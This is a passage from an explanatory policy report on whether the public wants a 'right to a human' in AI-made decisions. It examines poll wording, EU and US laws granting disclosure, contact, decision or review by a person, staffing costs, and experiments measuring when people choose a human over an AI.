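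So TechNet can truthfully say that most voters want a national policy, and the institute that few want to stop the states in the meantime. TechNet's result also doesn't show how strict voters want that policy to be. A voter who wanted Congress to require a right to a human in every hospital would have chosen the same option as one who wanted Congress to leave AI companies alone.

Readers also can't judge a question by the company that asked it. Morning Consult conducted another poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) surveyed 750 people in May, whom its file name describes as Republican voters. Of these, 81% said the federal government should be able to delay the release of an AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious threat. The question presupposes that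 the experts are right. It would be harder to answer if respondents were told that the experts might be wrong, or that the delay might keep a useful product off the market for a year.

### The cost that none of these questions names

The costs in all these polls fall mainly on AI companies or the country as a whole. Critics in the AI Policy Institute's questions warn about red tape, expensive compliance and slower innovation. TechNet's questions are about startups and competition with China. The conjoint experiment mentions no costs except the chance to promote innovation. None of the questions asks respondents to pay anything themselves.

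The Maryland survey comes closest to naming a cost. One of its arguments against testing is that regulation would slow development, lose some of the benefits of AI, and lead AI businesses to pass their costs on to consumers. Sixty percent found this argument convincing, but they may have been persuaded by the first two points rather than the price. The argument also gives no figure for how much consumers would pay.

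A right to a human would have a different kind of cost, because someone has to employ the humans. A hospital, court, school or benefits office would need enough staff for everyone who asked for a person, and would have to pay for them through taxes, fees or cuts to other services. If it hired too few, people would have to wait, and some with a legal right to a human might still use the AI because it was available immediately.

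The cost of a right to a human depends on how many people would use it, which may differ from how many want to have it. A hypothetical benefits office might handle 100,000 inquiries a year, each of which would take a person 15 minutes. If people asked for a human in 30% of cases, the office would need 7,500 hours of staff time, or about five employees at 1,500 hours each. If they asked in 79% of cases, it would need about 13. The office couldn't determine how many employees it needs from a survey that finds 79% support for the right.

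Support for a right to a human would probably fall if a question mentioned the drawbacks, but the existing evidence gives little idea of how far. If it fell by the 19 points that separate the two formats in the AI Policy Institute's poll, between 54% and 60% of respondents would still want the right in the four settings that the Johns Hopkins team asked about. The Maryland surveys suggest a much smaller drop. But both the poll and the Maryland surveys tested arguments about innovation and government power. People who don't mind AI companies filling in more forms may feel differently about waiting longer to see a doctor.

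Researchers could use a conjoint experiment to describe a right to a human with varying waiting times and tax increases, and estimate how much support falls with each extra week or dollar. The Program for Public Consultation already puts prices in questions on other subjects. In March 2026, it asked about spending up to $24 billion on more rental vouchers for people who are elderly, disabled or very poor, and 89% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans were in favor. This shows that a policy can have broad support even when the question names a large public cost. To ask a similar question about a right to a human, researchers would first have to estimate what it would cost.

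## What a right to a human would mean in law

Estimating the cost of a right to a human requires defining the right first. The phrase can cover four entitlements: to be told that AI is in use, to speak to a person, to have a person make the decision, and to have a person review the decision afterwards. A law can grant any of these without the others, and most existing laws leave out at least one.

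### Four entitlements and one refused claim

Suppose a woman applies for food assistance. An AI system reads her payslips, mistakes a one-off payment for monthly income, and refuses the claim.

If she only has a right to be told, she gets a notice that the office used AI. The refusal stands, though she may check the figures more carefully than if she assumed a caseworker had read the payslips.

A right to speak to a person lets a claimant phone the office and reach someone who can look up the claim. This may be enough to find a mistake, but the person who answers may have no power to correct it.

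If she has a right to have a person decide, a caseworker judges the claim from the start and may notice that the payment was a one-off. The AI could still read the payslips and suggest an answer. The hardest part of drafting such a law is probably settling how much the AI can do before the decision stops being the caseworker's.

A right to review means that if a person objects to being refused money, someone with the power to overturn the refusal looks at it again. She may eventually get her money, but it will be late, and only if she knows to ask.

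### Which of the four people want

| Entitlement | Closest survey result |
|---|---|
| To be told | 76–77% want disclosure when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them (Rutgers) |
| To speak to a person | 73–79% want a right to a human, depending on the setting (Johns Hopkins) |
| To have a person decide | Fewer than 10% would let AI make the final call unsupervised (Rutgers) |
| To have a person review | 79% want a right to a human when an AI "decides against you" (Johns Hopkins) |

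The Johns Hopkins results match these entitlements only loosely. The researchers' phrase about interacting with another person fits the second entitlement best, but respondents may have had the third in mind. Someone who wants a human in court probably cares more about who judges the case than about who answers the phone.

Disclosure is the simplest of the four, and people seem to think they get too little of it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of adults said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI.

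About half of the Rutgers respondents wanted no AI at all in decisions such as parole or priority for a medical procedure. This goes further than any entitlement on the list concerning who decides. A right to have a person decide wouldn't satisfy these respondents if that person could see an AI's recommendation.

The March Quinnipiac University Poll suggests that this wish to exclude AI depends on the task and on how well people think AI performs it. Interviewers asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool was more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% preferred to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

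The stated accuracy probably explains some of the difference from Rutgers. The task matters too, because reading a scan has a right answer, while deciding who goes first for surgery also requires judging what is fair.

The 81% who chose a human and AI together are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question mentioned no extra cost or wait, which made the combination sound like a free second opinion. The 14% who chose a human alone turned down a tool they had just heard was more accurate, so they gave up more, unless they didn't believe it. They outnumbered the people who chose AI alone by more than four to one.

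### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the oldest of the main laws on this subject. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is close to a right to have a person decide. Other articles require organizations to tell people about such decisions.

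Article 22 has three exceptions. An organization can automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, which amounts to a right to review.

The woman with the refused claim would probably come under the third exception, because benefits agencies act under national law. For that exception, the article only requires the authorizing law to include "suitable measures" to protect people. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards, but preambles aren't binding in themselves. So her right to a human depends more on national law than a bank customer's does.

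The word "solely" also limits the article. If a caseworker genuinely considers the claim, Article 22 doesn't apply, however much the AI's suggestion influenced the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have agreed. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their February 20 draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appears to drop the change. That was a negotiating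 draft, and the European Parliament also has a say in the final text.

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure and explanation but adds no right to a human decision. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 26(11), organizations that use AI to make or help make decisions in listed "high-risk" areas must tell the people concerned. The list includes eligibility for public benefits, so it covers the refused claim. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this is a duty on organizations, so the woman could not use it to demand a caseworker.

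The high-risk rules are not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to set new dates for the duty in Article 26(11). The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had taken effect that month and postponed the rules for listed uses to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation relies on the same list, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

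### The White House Blueprint

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is the US document closest to what the Johns Hopkins respondents supported, but it has no legal force. The Biden administration published it in October 2022. Two of its five principles for automated systems are that people should get notice and an explanation, and that they should be able to opt out in favor of a human "where appropriate" and reach a person who can quickly consider and fix problems.

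Together, these principles include all four entitlements. The Blueprint also called for human consideration of high-risk decisions in criminal justice, employment, education and health, areas that overlap heavily with the survey's settings. But it was a statement of policy that created no enforceable rights, and the phrase "where appropriate" left open when a person would be entitled to a human, which a law would have to specify.

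### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the broadest of the new state laws. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services, including public benefits.

Under this law, the woman would have several rights:

- Before the decision, the office must give notice that it uses AI. A prominent public notice or a link is enough.
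- Within 30 days of the refusal, it must describe the decision and the AI's role in plain language.
- She can ask it to correct inaccurate personal data, such as the one-off payment that the AI recorded as monthly income. She can't demand a correction to a score or a prediction.
- She can ask for "meaningful human review", which the office must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law doesn't entitle her to have a person decide the claim initially, or to reach one by phone. It excludes customer service triage and the communication of decisions, so the office could also use AI for its letters and phone line.

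It is unclear whether the law binds government offices. Its duties apply to any "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a contractor processing claims better than a state agency. But the act also describes how schools can comply through a "district complaint or appeal process", so the legislature apparently expected it to cover at least some public bodies.

The law does little for the two settings where the Johns Hopkins respondents most wanted a human, medical care and legal proceedings. Legal proceedings are not on the list. Health care is, but the law exempts most hospitals, doctors and health plans because the federal health privacy law HIPAA already covers them. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though they have further duties when AI decides who gets financial help or makes employment decisions.

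Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, businesses usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, criticizes the law for its many exemptions and for not letting individuals sue.

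Enforcement will probably not begin on January 1. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. In April, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's motion to block the law. The state also can't penalize companies for anything they do up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state's agreement not to enforce the act also covers the law that replaces it. So Coloradans will probably have a right to human review for some time before the state can punish anyone for refusing it.

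Someone refused benefits may not need the new law to get a review, though. Federal rules already require states to offer a hearing to people refused food stamps or Medicaid. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. These rights apply whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision. For public benefits, a right to speak to a person or to have one decide would add more to existing law than another right to review.

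### California

California has two sets of rules, one for consumers and one for employees. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the consumer rules, which implement the state's privacy act, in September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares these rules with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and they don't cover insurance or public benefits, so the woman would get nothing from them.

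A lender would have to notify loan applicants before using AI, and then either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Opting out resembles a right to have a person decide, while the appeal is a right to review. The lender chooses which to offer, so applicants can't insist on a human decision from the start. A separate exception covers some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

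California's rules apply only if AI replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law has a lower threshold and applies whenever the output has a real effect on the outcome. If a loan officer seriously considers an AI's recommendation and follows it, Colorado's law applies but California's rules do not.

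Some critics said California's draft rules could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The regulator then narrowed the definition.

SB 947, the law for employees, gives stronger protection in a smaller area. Newsom vetoed a 2025 version as overly broad but signed this one in September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If they rely primarily on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or peer reviews. Employers must also give the worker written notice and the name of a person who can explain the decision, as Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports. These duties start on July 1, 2027, according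 to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

A national poll offers some evidence of demand for this kind of law. In March, 80% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. But the question was about assigning tasks and schedules, which SB 947 still lets an AI do.

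### The call center bill

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, is the clearest proposal for a right to speak to a person. A business that uses AI for customer service would have to say so at the start of each call or online exchange, and transfer the customer "immediately" to a human in the United States on request. Where possible, customers would be able to make that request just by saying "agent".

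Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House also has a version. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Most of the bill concerns jobs. It would also penalize companies that move call centers abroad, and it would require transfers to go to someone in the United States even if a human elsewhere could answer sooner. Its customer service rules cover only for-profit organizations, so they could help a patient reach a human at a for-profit hospital but not help the woman with the refused claim reach one at her benefits office.

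| Law or proposal | Be told | Speak to a person | Have a person decide | Have a person review | Covers the benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions | Under two exceptions | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | No, only an explanation | Yes, from December 2027 |
| White House Blueprint (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | No | No | If commercially reasonable | Probably |
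| California consumer rules | Yes | No | If the business chooses an opt-out | If the business chooses an appeal | No |
| California SB 947 | Yes | After the decision | AI can't decide alone | If AI was the main basis | No |
| Call center bill (not passed) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Every row includes disclosure, the cheapest of the four to provide. Apart from the Blueprint, only the call center bill would let people reach a human from the start of a conversation, and it leaves out courts, public schools and government offices. Legislators could enact any of the three state measures and truthfully call it a "right to a human," but most of the Johns Hopkins respondents would still not have the right that the researchers described to them.

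### Cost and delay

Business groups object to the cost of these rules. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the new law on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation that represents more than three million businesses. Crenshaw complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost and asked for at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules come out. If the state would agree only to stagger the deadlines, Crenshaw wanted it to start with the most important obligations, such as human review.

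It is fair to complain that there is no cost estimate, but the cost varies greatly between the entitlements. Suppose a hypothetical office receives 100,000 claims a year and refuses 20,000 of them. Each caseworker works 1,500 hours a year and needs half an hour to decide a claim and an hour to review a disputed one.

| What a person must do | Claims handled by a person | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
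| Decide every claim | 100,000 | 33 |
| Decide every claim the AI would refuse | 20,000 | 7 |
| Review refusals when asked, if a quarter of those refused ask | 5,000 | 3 |

The option in the middle row lets AI approve people but not turn them down. It would have helped the woman without her having to do anything, at about a fifth of the cost of having caseworkers decide everything. California has had a similar rule for health insurers since January 2025. They can use AI to process treatment requests, but only a physician or another qualified health professional can refuse one as medically unnecessary.

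Colorado addresses the problem of cost with the phrase "commercially reasonable", which protects a small landlord from having to hire a reviewer. But the phrase could also reward a company whose AI refuses a great many people, because the company would face more requests for review and could then argue that reviewing them all was too expensive.

A right to speak to a person is harder to provide cheaply, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose that an office gets 12 calls an hour and each takes 15 minutes on average. This is three hours of work per hour, but three people would not be enough, since calls sometimes come in bunches. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, gives these results if calls arrive at random:

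| Staff on duty | Callers who have to wait | Average wait, all callers | Staff time spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 7.6 minutes | 25% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.8 minutes | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.5 minutes | 50% |

Even if staff are idle half the time, one caller in ten can't get through immediately. Complying with a strict reading of "immediately" in the call center bill would therefore be very expensive, especially for small businesses. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that industry analysts warned the bill could create more problems than it solves.

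A law could avoid much of this expense by requiring a callback within a day or two, which lets an office spread out the work. A short delay matters little to someone with a question about a bill, but more to someone who has been refused food assistance. Waits for a review could be much longer. Colorado's act gives businesses 30 days to explain a refusal but sets no deadline for completing the review, so unless the attorney general's rules add one, a claimant could go months without money before winning.

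### Human error and bias

People make mistakes and have prejudices too, so adding a person could make decisions worse. Whether it does depends on how well the person can tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and a doctor working alone would misread 100. The doctor sees the AI's reading and has the final say.

If the doctor corrects 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes and wrongly overrules it on 10 other scans, they make 40 errors together, fewer than either would make alone. If the doctor corrects the same 20 but wrongly overrules the AI on 40 other scans, the total is 70, and patients would have done better with the AI alone. The 81% who chose a combination in the Quinnipiac poll may have been picturing the first case, but the question did not rule out the second.

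This is a stronger argument against having a person decide everything than against review on request. A reviewer sees the cases that people dispute, which are more likely than average to contain a mistake. They can also supply information that the AI lacked. The woman knows that her payment was a one-off, and even a caseworker who is less accurate than the AI on most claims could correct this one once she explained that.

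Review on request, however, favors people who read the notice, understand it and feel able to complain. Someone who is ill or doesn't read English well may be just as likely to get a wrong decision and less likely to challenge it. A rule that only a person can refuse a claim doesn't have this problem, although caseworkers may still treat some applicants worse than others. The risk of bias isn't a reason to prefer either caseworkers or an AI without evidence about the particular office and system, but testers can at least check an AI for bias by submitting thousands of invented claims that differ only in, say, the applicant's name.

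### Reviewers who merely approve

A reviewer with hundreds of files and a few minutes for each will tend to approve whatever the AI recommends. The AI then in effect makes the decision, even though the person affected has a legal right to a human.

Legislators have tried to prevent reviewers from merely deferring to the AI by defining what a review must involve. The Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to "default to the system output". SB 947's requirement of other evidence is easier to check, because an investigator can see whether the reviewer opened the personnel file. It is much harder to prove that someone who read everything and agreed with the AI was merely deferring to it.

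The number of decisions that reviewers overturn can help show whether they are really checking. If 5% of disputed refusals are wrong, a careful reviewer should overturn about one in 20. The chance of finding nothing to overturn in 20 files is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so upholding 20 refusals in a row proves little. For 100 files the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so there would be good reason to suspect a reviewer who overturned none of them. An office could also add a few files with known mistakes and see how many the reviewers catch. Colorado requires businesses to keep records of their compliance for three years, but the act itself doesn't require them to publish how often reviewers change a decision.

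The problem is more serious under California's consumer rules, because genuine human involvement exempts a business from all the rules on automated decisions. A lender whose staff accept whatever the AI recommends could claim this exemption and send no notice. The lender would be breaking the rules, since its staff are not really analyzing anything, but applicants would have little reason to suspect that an AI had turned them down.

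## What people choose when a human and an AI are both available

In the Morning Consult poll that the Washington AI Network released in May 2026, 28% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week for information about a symptom or medication, and 21% had used one for a legal question. This behavior may seem to conflict with what people tell pollsters, since the Johns Hopkins respondents most wanted a right to a human in medicine and law.

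Using a chatbot by choice is different from having no alternative. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight can ignore the answer and see a doctor in the morning. But if a clinic replaces the nurse on its phone line with an AI, patients who call can no longer choose to talk to a person. Of these two cases, a right to a human would affect only the clinic. Someone who uses chatbots every day might want that right because they have seen chatbots make mistakes.

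The same poll supports this reading. Only 8% of adults were open to AI replacing primary care doctors, so at least seven in ten of those who had asked a chatbot a medical question in the past week (at least 20% of all adults) were not open to it. When Morning Consult asked adults whom they trusted more, 63% chose doctors and 16% chose AI.

Reported use is also weak evidence of preference, because it leaves out what else was available. Some of the 21% with a legal question probably asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer. To find out whether people prefer a human or an AI, researchers have to offer both and record the choice.

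### Job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied this choice among people applying for real jobs. They worked with a company in the Philippines that recruits customer service staff for American and European firms. From March to June 2025, the company randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another by phone, and the 13,396 applicants in the third group could choose either interviewer.

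Of those who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied online and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site in person.

Convenience probably explains part of this. The AI could interview people at any hour, including right after they received the invitation. Among online applicants who started a job, the average time from application to interview was 0.6 days with the AI and 1.9 days with a human, although the medians were closer (0.3 and 0.5 days). The way the company offered the choice may also have raised the online figure. If online applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already talking to the AI may have found it easiest to continue. At the recruitment sites, a human recruiter offered the choice, and most people still chose the AI.

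Applicants' general opinions about AI made little difference to their choice. Of those who expected AI to affect them well at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them badly. Only 14% of the people invited to this follow-up survey completed it, but the results suggest that someone can worry about AI and still choose it when it is quicker.

The applicants gave up less than the 78% suggests, because they were choosing only whom to speak to. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the company told applicants so. The result is therefore evidence about a right to speak to a person, but it doesn't show that applicants would have let the AI decide whether to hire them.

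American job seekers seem to care a good deal about having a human involved in hiring decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 of them choose between hypothetical systems for screening applications. Human involvement affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. People may be more willing to accept errors, though, when they don't risk losing a real job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the organization if a human manager then reviewed the decision.

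In the Philippine experiment, 22% of applicants picked the human when they had a choice. When the company gave them only the AI, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, so most people who would have preferred a human seem to have accepted the AI when it was the only way to get the job. An employer that counted only the applicants who walked out would greatly underestimate how many wanted a person.

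Earlier research had suggested that people would react much worse to learning they were talking to a machine. In a 2019 field experiment on sales calls, Xueming Luo and colleagues found that customers bought far less if a chatbot identified itself at the start. The Philippine AI also identified itself immediately, yet applicants accepted 92% of the job offers that followed its interviews, compared with 94% after human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but rated the interviews as equally fair. Better technology may explain some of the contrast with 2019. The situation may also matter, because job applicants have a stronger reason to stay on the line than people who receive sales calls.

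The 78% figure may not apply to Americans, or to matters more serious than a 10-to-20-minute interview. The applicants wanted entry-level jobs, most were in their twenties, and those who answered the survey were more than twice as likely to expect good effects from AI as bad ones. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended. The company supplied the data, but Jabarian and Henkel report that it had no role in the analysis.

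Offering a choice can also hurt some applicants. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability, though recruiters in the online part of the experiment couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen their interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants do worse when employers use this information than when employers assign interviewers at random. A law that lets people ask for a human may therefore also need to stop organizations from using that choice against them.

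### Customer service

Chatbots usually answer sooner than people but solve fewer problems. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) surveyed 400 people in two waves about a recent experience with a chatbot or a person.

| Recent customer service experience | Chatbot | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the problem solved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
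| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The researchers then turned this trade-off into a game. Participants in the United States chose repeatedly between waiting for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and starting immediately with a chatbot, which might fail and send them to wait for an agent. They had to sit through three of their choices before they were paid, so slower choices made them wait longer.

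The average time in the chatbot channel is

expected time = time with chatbot + (1 − p) × (wait for agent + time with agent)

where p is the chance that the chatbot solves the problem. If every stage takes 20 seconds, the live agent takes 40 seconds in total. A chatbot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average, and one that succeeds 75% of the time takes 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds. Someone who cared only about time would choose the better chatbot.

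Many participants avoided the two-stage process even when the researchers removed all mention of humans and chatbots and made the length of every stage certain. They then picked it in 4.3 to 4.5 of every 11 choices, whereas people who only wanted to save time would have picked it in 5.5. Participants chose it even less when they couldn't be sure the first stage would work. Calling the first stage a chatbot made them choose the process less still, but only when the waits were longer.

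When the human and the chatbot performed equally well, participants had no clear preference. In one test, 56 of 113 people chose the live agent, and in another, 49 of 100 did. However, the live agents in these tests were simulated on a screen. When research assistants acted as the agents in a real chat, participants avoided the chatbot somewhat more, so the even split may understate the appeal of a human agent.

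These results suggest that much of the hostility to customer service chatbots comes from having to get past one to reach a person, which many companies require. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how customers of the online retailer Alibaba who have a problem after a purchase talk to a chatbot first and can reach a human if it fails. Such a company could truthfully say that it offers a human, but customers who have already explained the problem to a chatbot may not appreciate the offer. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience.

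Knowing the waiting times also changes what people choose. When Kagan and colleagues displayed the average total time for each channel, chatbot use rose by as much as 20 percentage points in the version with longer waits. Those waits averaged under two minutes, so the experiment can't show how people would choose between an AI today and a caseworker next week.

### Medicine

In 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use medical AI even when it performed as well as a doctor. More recent experiments suggest that this reluctance depends on what the AI does and whether a clinician is present. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University asked US adults about hypothetical medical visits. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients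 More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. People were also more likely to choose the AI when it performed better.

Some researchers have used waiting time as a price. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Australian women considered several ways of reading screening scans, which two humans normally read. The researchers estimated how much faster the results would have to arrive for women to accept each use of AI:

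| Use of AI | Results would have to arrive sooner by |
|---|---|
| AI replaces one of the two human readers | 10 days |
| AI sorts the scans first | 21 days |
| AI reads the scans alone | 39 days |

Results would have had to arrive 39 days sooner to make up for removing both human readers. Women waited 14 days for results at the time, so that would have meant getting them 25 days before the scan. The figure can't be taken literally, but it indicates a strong dislike of AI working alone. Replacing one reader was the only option that faster results could realistically have made up for.

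Caregivers of seriously ill children gave almost the opposite impression in *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care*. From the caregivers' hypothetical choices, the researchers predicted that 97.5% would use an AI-supported telemedicine service that responded within six hours, and 97.4% would use the same service with doctors and nurses instead. Predicted use of the AI-supported service fell to 55.0% if it took 48 hours to respond. A parent whose child is in pain may care about little except a quick answer. The responses may also differ because the AI here supported a service, whereas the Australian women were considering an AI that would read the scan by itself.

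A right to a human that came with a two-day wait could be worth very little to people like these caregivers. Few researchers have measured this kind of trade-off. The review *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* includes 27 choice experiments on health AI, of which eight estimated how much people would pay and two estimated how much time they would give up.

Patients can also use AI and still want a doctor. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* studied patients preparing for surgery, some of whom used ChatGPT under a doctor's supervision to learn about the operation, while others saw only a doctor. Both groups said they would rather have less accurate information from a doctor than more accurate information from an AI alone, and using ChatGPT during the consultation didn't significantly change that preference.

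### Emotional support

People sometimes choose a human even when they think the AI does better work. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports experiments in which participants imagined distressing events, such as a father's sudden death, and chose whether to read a sympathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. Each reply really came from the source they chose, and they didn't have to wait for either.

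Participants chose the human 57% of the time in the first experiment and 58% in the second. But they rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. In a third experiment, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose writing had earned high ratings. The AI's replies were then rated only about 0.2 points higher, and participants chose the human 62% of the time. Participants again preferred humans when describing situations from their own lives.

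So the quality of the replies can't fully explain why people wanted a human. Some apparently value hearing from a person for its own sake, in which case better AI would not remove the demand for a right to a human. But the preference was fairly mild. People chose the AI around four times in ten, even though a human has obvious appeal as a source of sympathy.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reported a much stronger preference. Participants shared an emotional experience and chose between an immediate reply from an AI and a human reply after a wait. According to Nautilus, forty percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human. It is hard to believe that all of them would have done so, and the answer is probably better evidence of how strongly they felt than of how long they would wait. According to the Harvard Business School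 AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even if that person would not reply.

Rubin and colleagues also told some participants that an AI-written reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People found the same reply less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it. But people don't always rate human replies higher when they know the source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt about equally heard by humans and AI when the researchers labeled both correctly.

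A disclosure rule could therefore leave people fairly satisfied with an AI's answers and still lead many of them to choose a human next time. A hospital or benefits office that relied on satisfaction scores could easily miss this, because patients or claimants might rate the AI highly even if they would have chosen a person if asked.

### Measuring demand for the right itself

The most direct measure of demand for a human would be how many people opt out of an AI when they know how long they would wait for a human or what it would cost. A benefits office could offer every caller an AI immediately or a caseworker after a randomly assigned wait of zero, half an hour, a day or a week. If 60% chose the caseworker with no wait but only 10% did with a day's wait, most of the people who wanted a caseworker would not want one enough to wait a day. If 40% still chose the caseworker with a week's wait,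 the office would have good reason to hire more caseworkers.

Charging claimants for a human would be unfair, but the office could offer a small credit, say $5, to those who use the AI. Anyone who turned it down would show that a human was worth more than $5 to them. In *AI as Doctors*, Chan and Cutler (2026) registered a similar survey experiment on medical care, to run from February to July 2026. They planned to estimate what people would pay for an AI or a human doctor, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so participants would not spend any money or live with the result.

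The office would also have to test how it presents the choice, because far more people will probably tick a box marked "caseworker" than will find out that they have a right to one and ask. It should not count everyone who gives up on the AI as wanting a human. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which only about 25% of invited applicants completed an AI interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and many of those who didn't complete it might have skipped one with a human too.

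Even a perfect count of opt-outs would not fully measure what people want, because people can value a right they rarely use. Few people would give up the right to appeal a court's decision, though most never use it. To measure how much people value being able to reach a human, researchers could let them choose in advance between an AI-only service with a small reward and a service with no reward that lets them switch to a human at any time. Some would probably turn down the reward and then never ask for a human.

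The opt-out rate matters more for staffing. If claimants asked for a human as often as the Philippine applicants did (18% online and 31% in person), the benefits office in the earlier staffing example would need three to five employees instead of 13. Claimants worried about losing their income might well ask more often than job applicants.

None of the experiments described here measured real opt-outs by Americans in a hospital, court, school or benefits office. Organizations that already let people switch to a human could use their own records to estimate roughly how often people do so, provided they recorded how long people expected to wait. California's consumer rules could produce more data from January 2027, when lenders that offer an opt-out from automated decisions will be able to count how many applicants use it.

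## Whether public support has changed votes and laws

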